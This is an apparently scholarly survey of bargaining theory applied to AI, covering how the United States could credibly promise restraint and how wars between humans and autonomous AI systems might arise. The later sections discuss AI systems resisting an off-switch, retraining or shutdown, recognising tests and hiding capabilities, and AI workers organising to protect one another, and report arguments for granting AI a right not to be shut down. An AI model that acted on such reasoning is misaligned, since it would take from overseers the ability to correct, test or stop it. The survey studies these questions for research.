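Most deals that rivals could make over advanced AI, such as sharing its wealth or guaranteeing each other's independence, depend on the stronger side keeping a promise it could later break. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could make a believable promise not to end another country's existence as a state, even if AI gave it the power to do so.

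The United States could try to show its rivals that it has no wish to destroy them. That would be enough if they feared it only because they didn't know its intentions. But if the United States would be tempted to break its promise once it was stronger, it would also have to make breaking the promise unprofitable or impossible.

The earlier difficulties apply here too, because AI could make today's penalties trivial and a state's intentions could change. Patell and Guest call such a change the "type shift problem", after "type", the game theorists' word for a player's hidden characteristics.

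Suppose B would lose 10 by fighting a preventive war and 50 by being destroyed by A. B will attack if it sees more than a 20% chance (10/50) that A's present leaders will become aggressive by the time A is dominant, even if it is certain that they are restrained now.

Some Americans might regard any reassurance as a concession to an enemy. Patell and Guest reply that reassurance would also benefit the United States, because a war with a strong rival would do the country great harm even if it won. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the standoff stable, even though this made it less able to win a nuclear war.

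### Why an aggressive state would make the same gestures

Patell and Guest use the political scientist Kai Quek's classification of costly signals, which sorts them by when a state incurs the cost and whether its later behaviour affects that cost.

| Kind of signal | When A pays | Example | Would it restrain an aggressive A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Spending money on a mobilisation | No |
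| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a military base abroad | No |
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break | Only if the penalty exceeds the gain |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it gets the money back if it keeps its promise | A deposit | Only if the deposit exceeds the gain |

The paper's appendix shows why sunk costs fail to signal restraint. Suppose A is about to gain a decisive advantage. Destroying B would be worth 100 to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one. B will attack first unless A makes some sacrifice, and if B attacks, each side loses 10.

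A restrained A will give up at most 10 for the gesture, since beyond that it would do better to accept the war. An aggressive A will give up as much as 110, because the gesture spares it the 10 it would lose in a war and lets it take the 100 later. An aggressive A will therefore match any sacrifice a restrained A is willing to make, and B learns nothing from seeing it. Sunk costs can show that a state is willing to fight, because a state that cares less about the dispute won't incur them, but they can't show restraint here because the aggressive state has the most to gain from being trusted.

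Installment costs fail for the same reason. A incurs them whether or not it destroys B, so they don't affect what it prefers to do once it is dominant.

Tying hands can work because the penalty applies only if A breaks its promise. If an aggressive A gains 100 by destroying B, a penalty of 60 would still leave it a gain of 40, but a penalty of more than 100 would deter it. B would then be safe even without knowing whether A was aggressive.

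Patell and Guest doubt that the damage to America's reputation from breaking a promise of restraint could be large enough to deter it. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Other governments could not easily punish a state with a decisive advantage either. Such a state would lose the admiration it could have had if it ruled as a tyrant, but that loss probably wouldn't be enough to stop it.

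Congress could make a first strike politically harder by requiring presidents to consult it beforehand, but it would have to draft the law carefully. A bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. Patell and Guest point out that a quick strike with AI-designed weapons might not meet either condition.

A pledge would reveal A's intentions in one special case. An aggressive A might fear that B would catch up if A left its advantage unused. If it counts that as a loss of 15, and the penalty for breaking the pledge is more than 110, it would rather fight now, at a loss of 10, than sign. Only a restrained A would sign, so B would know which kind of A it faced, but there would still be a war if A refused.

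### Deposits

Reducible costs don't depend on voters or foreign governments being willing to punish a broken promise. The United States could put assets in escrow with a third party, which would return them only if the United States kept its promise. In the example, the deposit would have to be worth more than 100 to an aggressive A.

One difficulty is when to return it. If the United States got its deposit back after ten years, it could wait ten years and then attack. Patell and Guest suggest using something that it could leave in escrow for ever and still use, such as AI chips. It could house a large number of them in a country it doesn't control and run them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. (Chips age quickly, so it would have to keep replacing them.)

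It is also hard to decide how large the deposit should be. A deposit worth 5% of a year's economic output would be worth only 0.5% if AI made the economy ten times larger. Patell and Guest suggest deposits that grow with the economy, or deposits of objects that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

Finally, a dominant state might take its deposit back by force. But the host could destroy the assets as soon as an attack on anyone began, so the United States would have to strike its victim and the host at the same time. Patell and Guest accept that the United States is very unlikely to agree to such an arrangement today.

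One possible mechanism would automatically lock or destroy important American assets, such as the power supply of military data centres, if it detected an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar structure. After a complaint of serious violations, United Nations sanctions would return at the end of a set period unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A mechanism that cut off a country's military computing would be much more dangerous if it went wrong, and an enemy might fake the evidence that triggered it.

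### Taking the option away

The United States could also try to make it impossible to use its AI to destroy a rival. Patell and Guest call this a "foreclosure guarantee". US AI systems might lack the abilities needed for the task, such as designing revolutionary weapons, or they might have those abilities but refuse to use them that way, whoever gave the order.

A modest first step would be to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers describe how their AI should behave. This would show something about American priorities even if officials could get around it. A guarantee would require AI that reliably refused to help violate that sovereignty, which nobody yet knows how to build. Users regularly get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine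 its behaviour, can also remove its refusals cheaply. A rival would therefore need to know that the United States had trained the model to refuse and that nobody had altered it since.

The rival would also need to know that there was no other powerful AI in a secret data centre. Proving that no such system exists is much harder than showing how a known one behaves.

Limits on what an AI will do may not cover what people do with its discoveries. An AI that refused to design weapons could still advance materials science or robotics, and engineers could use the results to build weapons. Blocking all such research would remove much of the reason for having the AI.

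AI systems also help build their successors. An AI that would never help destroy a country might help train one that would. In principle, each system could refuse to help build a successor that lacked the same guarantee. Patell and Guest warn that this would be extremely difficult to achieve and could be dangerous because it would make AI harder to correct. Someone could also use the same technique to make bad principles permanent.

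AI chips could enforce some limits. Researchers have proposed building in mechanisms, called "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", that would restrict how people can use the chips. These mechanisms may take several years to develop, and they would not stop people from turning permitted research into weapons.

Another proposal is to build restraint into the weapons themselves. "Active shields", which the engineer Eric Drexler described in 1987, are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Rivals would have to be sure that the weapons worked this way and made up most of the American arsenal. The weapons would also have to identify an attack correctly while both sides had reasons to deceive them. A narrower rule might be more practical. For example, a missile that shuts down when it enters a certain country's airspace only has to detect its location.

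### How much reassurance is enough?

None of these measures would fully reassure a government that was certain the United States wanted to destroy it and would gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest think real governments will be much less certain, so weaker measures may be enough.

In the example, B attacks if it thinks its chance of being destroyed is above 20%. If B is sure that A will become dominant, it will hold back only if it thinks the chance that A would abuse its position is below 20%. Suppose instead that B thinks there is a 50% chance that dominance is possible and, if so, a 60% chance that A will achieve it, which gives a 30% chance that A becomes dominant. B will then hold back as long as it thinks the chance of abuse is below about 67%. If B initially puts that chance at 80%, its overall risk is 24% and it attacks. Imperfect measures that lowered the 80% to 60% would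 reduce the overall risk to 18%, which is enough to prevent the war.

The measures may not have to be permanent. If B expects to catch up in a few years, it needs reassurance only until then.

Some signals could backfire. Patell and Guest suggest stricter oversight of secret programmes that develop AI-based weapons, but announcing it might make rivals think such weapons were close. If the announcement raised B's estimate of the chance that A would become dominant from 30% to 40%, but lowered the chance that A would then abuse its power from 80% to 60%, the overall risk of abuse would still be 24%. Patell and Guest think the benefits would probably outweigh the harm, since new oversight is only weak evidence that a weapon is decisive.

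### Giving up some of the power

A could also limit how strong it becomes. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, criticises the standard account of commitment problems for assuming that states can negotiate only over the prize. In his model, they can also trade the resources that determine who would win a war, and war never happens if both sides know all the facts, however large or fast the expected shift in power.

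In the earlier example of a prize worth 1 a year, A's chance of winning was about to jump from 50% to 90%, and B attacked because no promise could compensate it. But B would have accepted a rise to 55%. If A gives up enough future strength to keep its chance at 55%, it can give B all of this year's prize and keep 60% of the prize every year after that. A would gain by weakening itself in this way, because the deal is worth 5.4 to A and war is worth only 4.5.

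States have often made such bargains. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the navies of five powers, partly to restrain the fast-growing American fleet, and led to the destruction of 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In 1951 France and West Germany agreed to put their coal and steel industries under a common authority, which made it harder for either to prepare secretly for war. Chadefaux adds that many of these bargains may leave no record, because states sometimes avoid a build-up they expect would alarm others.

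Giving up military power can fail to make a promise of restraint believable. A state can scrap ships, but it can't easily give up knowledge or experience. Some capabilities, such as a first nuclear weapon, come in large units, so a state may have to concede too much or too little. The sources of military power may also be sources of wealth, so China, for example, might not be willing to slow its economic growth to reassure its neighbours.

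Promises to limit AI face three problems to some degree. First, a country could hand over chips or delete a model, but its researchers would still know how to build another. Second, one model might provide a large advantage all at once. Third, the computing power that worries a rival also runs profitable businesses. On the first problem, Chadefaux argues that knowledge matters mostly in combination with material things, which states can limit. For AI, the most important of these is probably computing power.

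### Paying a rival with technology

In a preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose that the leader in a race could share some of its technology if the follower agreed to stop racing. In their model, two states do research that eventually leads to "transformative AI", though neither knows how many discoveries it will take. Research can also cause accidents that harm both sides. Under the deal, the follower stops its research, and each time the leader makes a discovery it hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, the race resumes.

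Whether such a deal works can depend on how far the leader is ahead. In one example, a gap of two discoveries allows a deal. If the gap is only one, the follower would rather race because it has a good chance of winning. If it is three or more, the leader has too little to fear from a race to keep sharing. Higher stakes can also make cooperation easier. When the yearly harm from losing the race falls from 4 to 1 in the example, the deal fails at every gap, because the leader has too little to fear from a race even though the follower would still accept the deal.

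Some deals fail if the leader pays the follower money but work if it shares technology, while for others the reverse is true. Money can fail because the leader continues to pull ahead. Eventually the follower is too far behind to threaten a race, and the leader stops paying. The follower can foresee this and will start racing before it happens. The leader can foresee that too, so the deal falls apart at the beginning. Sharing technology keeps the follower close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep its side of the bargain.

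Stafford and Trager compare this with the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The first American and Soviet drafts would only have barred other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Countries without the weapons objected, and the final treaty also promised those countries help with civilian nuclear technology. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could develop them. The comparison can be disputed, because some scholars deny that the treaty was such a trade, and some evidence suggests that civilian help made countries more likely to seek weapons.

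The model ends when one side builds transformative AI, after which the loser suffers a fixed loss every year. It doesn't include war. A sharing deal might therefore prevent a reckless race, but it doesn't protect the follower from what the leader does after winning. A follower that feared destruction would also want another guarantee.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Nearly all these arrangements require one country to check what another is doing. Governments could avoid much of the cost of arms races by agreeing to limits and letting inspectors in, yet they rarely do. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to a tradeoff between transparency and security. Inspections must reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side gains a large military advantage.

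Suppose A promises B better terms as long as B doesn't build up its arms. In their model, B keeps the deal if

d × [s + t(1 − s)] × L ≥ d × s × G − k.

Here d is how much B values next year compared with this one, s is the chance that a year of secret building succeeds, and t is the chance that A detects a build-up that has not yet succeeded. L is what B loses if the deal collapses, G is how much better off B would be with its new weapons than after a collapse, and k is what B gives up in order to try. If d = 0.9, s = 0.2, L = 2 and k = 0.1, the chance of detection must be at least as high as shown below.

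| What B gains from successful cheating (G) | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 31% |
| 7 | 56% |
| 10 | 93% |
| 11 | Even 100% is not enough |

The more decisive the advantage from cheating, the more thorough the inspections must be. At some point no inspection is enough, because a build-up might succeed before anyone could stop it. If AI could give one side a decisive advantage, an agreement to limit it would be in the lower part of this table.

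More thorough inspections can also make the inspecting side stronger. Suppose a deal gives A 60 out of 100. In a war, each side would have an even chance of winning all 100, and each would lose 15 in the fighting. A expects 35 from attacking, so it keeps the deal. Now suppose inspectors learn where B's forces are and how to hit them, which raises A's chance of winning to 80%. A then expects 65 from attacking, which is more than the deal gives it.

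Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three periods that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections, although it had no weapons programme to hide, because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. This left other governments unsure whether Iraq's weapons programmes had ended, which contributed to the 2003 war.

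Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreements of the period covered large warships, which spies could count without inspectors. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

AI makes the problem worse because the same data centre may serve businesses, hospitals and the military. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note in *Dual Use Deception* that states want to limit dangerous military technology without giving up its civilian uses. Inspectors who looked closely enough to rule out a forbidden training run might also learn how to copy a company's best model.

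### What inspectors could check in 2026

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements and concludes that it is technically feasible to monitor the chips a country has declared. Inspectors could combine cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared work, and could switch off any chips whose use they couldn't verify.

New chips should also be fairly easy to track, because very few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory those processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines.

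Finding chips a country has hidden is much harder. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but they may miss smaller ones. Of an estimated 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It matched only about 15% of the total to specific buildings, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the detection of hidden chips to be the first part of an agreement to fail if developers learn to build dangerous AI with fewer chips. They consider only technical feasibility, not whether governments would let inspectors in.

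Some new methods could ease the conflict between transparency and security. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips without a processor that both sides have to trust. The records would be evidence of what the chips had done, but the method doesn't cover undeclared chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers limits on research itself and acknowledges that work on verification could also help people evade it.

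American and Chinese researchers have begun to study verification together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (November 2026) compared methods based on human oversight, mathematical or technical proof, and computing infrastructure. They found that the methods varied in maturity and needed more research and testing before the two countries could agree on practical arrangements.

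### Promises by both sides

The US and Chinese governments have started with easier commitments. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that they would also hold talks on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence". In November, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the two presidents wanted people to make major military decisions involving AI, though neither side had explained how this would work.

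A rival can't verify a statement promising restraint, and such a statement is easy to make. But Patell and Guest see some value in regular talks, because they give each side repeated chances to notice if the other's intentions are changing and to find out whether its own reassurances are working.

Michael Mazarr of RAND suggests in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while Patell and Guest want the leader to promise not to abuse its power. Mazarr accepts that the countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem, so he also calls for better intelligence about rival programmes, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and above all resilience, including the ability to retaliate.

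Mazarr's plan relies less on promises partly because he expects less danger. He thinks superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so neither country will suddenly face defeat. If he is wrong, a rival that could survive an attack today may still worry about its position next year. Investment meant to avoid falling behind could also look like an attempt to win.

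Among other measures for resilience, Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry. A country that did this would be safer from sabotage, but it would have more trouble proving that it had no undeclared chips.

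## Would AI systems acting for themselves fight for the same reasons?

Governments have had centuries of practice at judging one another's armies and intentions, but people would have much less to go on if they faced AI systems that pursued their own goals. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (*AI & Society*, January 2026) argues that the usual causes of war would be especially strong in such a conflict. Totschnig's *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence* (2023) criticized writers on AI risk for focusing on AI that pursued its assigned objective in harmful ways and overlooking AI that might attack people because it saw them as a threat to its existence.

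### Why each side might misjudge the other

The winner of a war between people and AI would be hard to predict. No such war has happened before, and developers measure AI mostly with tests, such as multiple-choice exams, whose scores nobody knows how to convert into a chance of winning a war. Goldstein adds that much of the fighting might be over information and computer networks, and that biological weapons may have no effect on data centres. Developers also can't read an AI system's plans in its code, because its strategies emerge from training.

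Two sides can be equally unsure and still agree on the odds, so Goldstein also needs reasons to expect disagreement. AI systems may analyse evidence differently from people. People may refuse to believe that machines could beat them, or even that machines are a party they can bargain with. Both sides also have reason to bluff, and bluffing may work better when the truth is hard to check.

Of these reasons, only bluffing fits Fearon's strict account. Human overconfidence might be common, but it is a mistake, not a rationalist cause of war. Developers can copy an AI system and test the copy thousands of times, an advantage no general has had over an enemy army. These tests are less useful if the system can recognize them and hides what it can do.

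### The off-switch as a shift in power

Goldstein expects AI to keep gaining on people. Models have improved at a fairly predictable rate as developers trained them with more data and computing power, but some abilities have appeared suddenly. Progress could become faster if AI is used to improve AI. People would then be the declining side, and would have the usual reason for a declining side to attack early, which is that they would be weaker if they waited.

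Some of the deals people would most want, such as one in which an AI system accepts an off-switch, also shift power. A system with almost any goal has reason to resist an off-switch, because it can't achieve the goal while switched off. Accepting the switch would also weaken the system in every later dispute.

The yearly model from the discussion of commitment problems shows the difficulty. The prize is worth 1 a year, each side values next year at 0.9 of this one, and each side loses 0.5 by fighting. Suppose the AI side has a 40% chance of winning today, so war is worth 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 to it. If an off-switch cut that chance to 5%, a later war would be worth nothing to the AI side, and people could keep the whole prize from next year on. They could offer at most this year's prize, worth 1, so the AI side would rather fight.

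Even with the switch left out, people would attack if the AI side's chance of winning were about to rise to 90%, just as the declining side attacked in the earlier example.

Goldstein sees no obvious compromise over self-improvement, since any improvement shifts power to some extent. But in the model, both sides can accept small shifts. People could accept a rise in the AI side's chance of winning from 40% to 45% if they got the whole prize this year. On the same terms, the AI side could accept a partial switch that lowered its chance to about 33%. It is hard to find a switch that works only partly, or an improvement whose effect on the odds both sides can predict.

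### Keeping a war limited

Goldstein treats the choice between limited and total war as a coordination problem. In his example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits it, that side gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Limiting the war is the better choice for a side if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

Human enemies often build that confidence without talking. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that they rely on focal points, which are conspicuous stopping places such as a river, a coastline or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. These limits work partly because they are symmetrical, so a country that bombs its enemy's cities can expect its own to be bombed.

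People and AI systems may have few such symmetries. An AI side might have no cities or civilians, so it would have nothing comparable to lose by attacking ours. Its data centres might be inside human cities, where they would be hard to attack without killing many people. This argument is more about how a war would escalate than why it would start. Still, a side that expects any war to become total has more reason to avoid one, and to strike hard if it thinks war is coming.

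Goldstein's proposals address his three causes of conflict. Better measurement and research into how AI systems work internally (interpretability) would reduce disagreement about strength. Limiting how quickly AI improves, and how much it is used to improve itself, would slow the shift in power. To create focal points, he suggests matching each human city with a particular group of AI computers, or giving AI systems a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica. He also suggests bringing AI systems into democratic politics, since democracies rarely fight each other.

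Some of these ideas conflict. Goldstein proposes building AI systems with very different designs to make it hard for them to unite against people. But systems that can't act together also can't make a joint promise, and a deal with one wouldn't bind the rest. A territory for AI would give both sides a border to respect, but it would also give AI systems a place to build up their power.

### Is there a party to bargain with?

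One online reader of Goldstein's introduction objected that neither humanity nor AI is likely to act as one side. Goldstein replied that the argument needs only one AI system, or a group acting together, that is powerful enough to compete with states. In the paper, he imagines how such a group might form, with AI workers first going on strike and later sharing funds and protecting one another.

Another reader compared an AI disaster to an earthquake or an asteroid, which nobody can negotiate with. The comparison would fit a system that didn't change its behaviour in response to offers or threats. The bargaining model wouldn't apply to such a system, and the only options would be to prevent the disaster or survive it.

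A third reader doubted that "human level" covers much of the range of AI ability. If AI passed from harmless to overwhelming in a few months, bargaining would matter only briefly. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, instead expect moderately powerful systems, which could do great damage but couldn't be sure of winning, to matter most in the short and medium term.

### Would legal rights keep the peace?

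The law currently treats an AI system as its developer's property. If the system's goals differ from the company's, the company has good reason to shut it down or retrain it, and the state will back the company. Salib and Goldstein argue that this would leave people and capable AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did. An attack by people includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. The payoffs in their illustration are as follows.

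| | People attack | People hold back |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI holds back** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is close to the earlier case of two states that each gain by striking first. It also resembles the problem of leaders who don't suffer the harms of war, since the company benefits from shutting down its AI while everyone shares the risk of retaliation. Threatening to punish AI for bad behaviour would not help much, because a system that already expects people to destroy it has little more to lose.

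One remedy is to give AI systems a right not to be shut down or have their goals changed. Suppose this right raises the AI side's payoff from obeying people to 1,500 and leaves people with 3,500. The AI side would then do better by obeying than by fighting, which would bring it 1,000. People would do better by exploiting its labour than by leaving it alone, which would bring them 3,000.

Salib and Goldstein think this peace would be fragile. If a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there is less to share, and people can't give the AI side more than 1,000 while keeping more than 3,000 for themselves. A promise to respect the right is also hard to believe, because every gain for the AI side comes at people's expense, and people would benefit from taking it back. If people expected AI to grow stronger, they would have a further reason to break the promise early.

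Salib and Goldstein instead favour letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue. No court could enforce an agreement between people and AI not to destroy each other, since a breach would leave nobody to sue. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as trading computing time for a medical discovery. If people and AI made billions of these bargains, each side would lose a great deal of future trade by attacking. Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI labs, discusses his own case for property rights in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026).

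In the table, trade would have to add more than 2,000 to each side's payoff from peace before either would prefer holding back to attacking a peaceful opponent. Even then, a side that expected an attack would still do better by attacking. If trade added 3,000, each side would need to be more than 50% confident that the other would hold back. If it added 11,000, that threshold would fall to 10%. Trade can therefore make peace possible and, if it is valuable enough, fairly robust to doubts about the other side.

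Salib and Goldstein argue that people would still have something to sell because of comparative advantage, the principle that trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 100 reports or make 20 repairs, while a person can write one report or make two repairs. The AI system gives up five reports for each repair it makes, while the person gives up half a report. If the AI system trades the person two reports for each repair, both gain.

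This shows only that trade is better than no trade. The AI system might gain more by taking the land and electricity that people use. Salib and Goldstein accept that a system strong enough to reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from us and face no risk in attacking. Contract rights then offer little protection, for the same reason that economic growth failed to protect a state whose rival gained a decisive advantage.

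### When would AI systems fight one another?

If courts can't bind the strongest AI systems, perhaps the systems could bind themselves. This matters most in disputes between AI systems. Clifton asks when such systems would end up in a conflict that is worse for all of them than some other possible outcome. Clifton assumes that the systems are rational, meaning that they maximise expected utility, which is the average value they place on the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they think each one is.

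Clifton's list of the causes of conflict includes Fearon's private information and commitment problems and adds miscoordination, in which the parties fail to reach a peaceful solution that was open to them. Clifton argues informally, by elimination, that a fuller version of the list is complete.

Two parties that know all the facts have a peaceful equilibrium if they can make promises that depend on each other's promises and can use a shared lottery. An equilibrium is a combination of plans that neither party would gain by abandoning alone. If every equilibrium between fully informed parties leads to conflict, they must lack at least one of those abilities. Parties with secrets may also fight because they can't or won't reveal them.

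That leaves cases in which a peaceful equilibrium exists but the parties fail to reach it. They may settle into a worse equilibrium, as when each prepares for total war because it expects the other to. Or they may not be in equilibrium, like two drivers who speed towards each other because each thinks the other will swerve. Clifton adds that a party might refuse to cooperate because it fears that its opponent punishes those who do, though this seems unlikely.

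Fearon left out miscoordination because he assumed that the parties would find an efficient equilibrium if there was one. Clifton's longer list doesn't rank the dangers. A trade dispute that wastes a little money and a war that kills billions both count as costly conflicts, which Clifton acknowledges as a limitation.

### Promises that depend on other promises

The step about conditional promises relies on a theorem in *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010). Schelling pointed out in 1956 that a negotiator can gain from an irreversible commitment, as *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) recounts. Making each side's commitment depend on the other's is harder, because the two commitments can contradict each other. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50, for example, no pair of prices can make both advertisements true.

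Kalai and colleagues avoid such circles by letting each commitment respond to the other side's commitment rather than to the resulting action. In their example, each spouse in a divorce can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, the lawyers cooperate. Neither spouse gains by switching to a tough lawyer, because the other side's lawyer would then be aggressive too.

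The theorem extends this to any game with two players and a limited number of moves. Suitable commitments can support any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if the other tried to minimize its payoff. One example resembles the indivisible prize. If both sides fight, each gets 2. If one fights and the other gives way, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets 0. A fair lottery over who gives way would be worth 5 to each, but after an ordinary lottery the loser would still fight.

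Under a conditional commitment, each side submits a number between 0 and 1 and binds itself to the outcome of a lottery. They add the two numbers and subtract 1 if the sum is 1 or more. The first side wins if the remainder is below one half, and otherwise the second side wins. If a side picks its number at random, the outcome is random whatever the other picks, so neither can rig the lottery. If one side refuses to take part, the other fights. Both prefer the lottery's expected payoff of 5 to the 2 they would each get from fighting, and the loser can't back out because it has already bound itself to the outcome.

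The theorem also supports lotteries with other odds. Any chance of winning between 20% and 80% gives each side at least 2. The theorem doesn't determine which lottery the sides will choose, and if each commits to a different one, neither lottery takes effect. Kalai and colleagues think talking beforehand would usually solve this. They also warn that the commitments they construct are mathematical and may have no natural counterpart in real life. The result can cover more than two players, but it rules out only gains from one player changing plans alone, so two countries might still gain by turning on a third together.

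AI systems might be able to make their cooperation depend on each other's code, because one computer program can read another. The simplest such program cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies will cooperate, but a difference of one character is enough to prevent this. A more forgiving program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 1%, and otherwise simulates its opponent and does what the opponent would do against it. The 1% chance stops two such programs from simulating each other forever, but it also lets a program that always defects exploit the forgiving program 1% of the time.

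### Proving strength without exposing a weakness

These results assume that neither side has secrets about its strength. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) extends them to cases where they do have such secrets. In the paper's main example, a country can prove how strong it is only by admitting inspectors, who would also discover its weak point.

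The example uses the earlier dispute over a prize of 100, in which B has a 20% chance of winning if it is weak and a 60% chance if it is strong. If B is equally likely to be weak or strong, A offers 10, and a strong B fights because fighting is worth 50 to it. B also has a vulnerable spot in one of two places. If A attacks the right place, A gains 5 and B loses 15. If A attacks the wrong one, A loses 8, so it won't attack on a guess.

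A strong B could let the inspectors in. A would then know that B was strong and offer 50, but it would also attack the weak point. B would end up with 35, which is less than it would get by keeping the inspectors out and fighting.

Now suppose A can make a binding promise before the inspection. It promises to give B 55 if B proves strong and 15 if B proves weak, and not to attack the weak point in either case. B lets the inspectors in only because A can't break that promise. A strong B gets 55 instead of 50, and a weak B gets 15 instead of 10. A keeps 45 or 85, an average of 65, compared with 60 from its tough offer.

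| What B can reveal | What a strong B does | What a strong B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that A can check | Fights | 50 |
| Its strength and weak point together, without conditions | Stays silent and fights | 50 |
| Its strength alone | Reveals it and settles | 50 |
| Both, but only to an A that has bound itself | Reveals both and settles | 55 |

Revealing strength alone works because of what game theorists call unravelling. A strong B loses nothing by proving its strength, and gains if A then offers even slightly more than 50, so A can infer that a silent B is probably weak. Conditional disclosure is therefore most useful when B can't prove its strength without also revealing its weaknesses. DiGiovanni and Clifton think this could happen with AI systems. A system might be able to show what it would do only by handing over its code or all the numbers inside its neural network, which an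 opponent could search for flaws to exploit.

They prove that parties who can make conditional commitments and disclosures can reach any possible outcome that gives each party at least what it could secure if the others tried to punish it. The limit that Fey and Ramsay found does not apply here, because a weak B cannot imitate a strong one under an inspection that nobody can fake.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also describe programs that could carry out such a deal by simulating one another. This requires that the programs be unable to detect whether they are in a simulation, because a program that could would cooperate in the simulation and cheat in the real interaction. AI systems' ability to recognise tests could therefore undermine this solution as well as human attempts to measure those systems.

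More basically, reading A's code helps B only if B knows that this code controls A's weapons. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that requiring parties to reveal their strategies or source code may be impractical. DiGiovanni and Clifton present their result as an upper limit on cooperation and say that current systems lack the abilities it requires.

Clifton describes two ways advanced AI systems might approach that limit. They could have copies of themselves inspect each other and send back only what the originals need to reach a deal. Or they could jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. If the successor controlled both sides' resources, neither side could exploit a later gain in strength. But both would have to give up their power at the same time, because whichever went first would be at the other's mercy.

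### What greater ability may not solve

Early AI systems might be able to start wars before they could do any of this, and a system that paused to become more transparent might put itself at a disadvantage. Other obstacles could last. Clifton suggests that a very complex AI civilisation's willingness to fight might depend on so many things that running resource-intensive simulations would be the only way to learn it. A rival that saw the results might still be unable to verify that they were genuine.

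AI systems that are honest and able to make binding promises can still fight if they make incompatible commitments. Suppose two systems are dividing resources worth 100, and each must decide whether to commit to taking at least 60 before it knows what the other has done. If both commit, they fight, and each gets 30. If neither does, each gets 50. If only one commits, it gets 60 and the other accepts 40. A system that thinks there is a 30% chance that the other will commit expects 51 from committing and 47 from staying flexible, so it commits. If both reason this way, they fight, even though each thought there was only a 30% chance that the other would commit.

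The systems could each add a rule for settling clashes, such as a second round of bargaining if their first commitments conflict. That helps if their rules are compatible, but they may have to choose those rules under the same uncertainty.

Some AI systems might also mind fighting less. Clifton calls such preferences conflict-prone. They include a taste for risk, a refusal to stop punishing an opponent, and spite, which means valuing another's losses for their own sake. In the basic example, both sides prefer peace when A gets between 60 and 80, and spite narrows this range.

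| Value each side puts on a loss of 1 to the other | Shares for A that both prefer to war |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60 to 80 |
| 0.5 | 66.7 to 73.3 |
| 0.9 | 69.5 to 70.5 |
| 1 | None |

At a spite level of 1, an actor values hurting the other side as much as helping itself, so the destruction caused by war is no longer a loss for both sides. Clifton thinks such extreme spite is unlikely. Milder spite still matters because it narrows the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, and they can easily miss a range of one point when they are unsure of the odds of winning.

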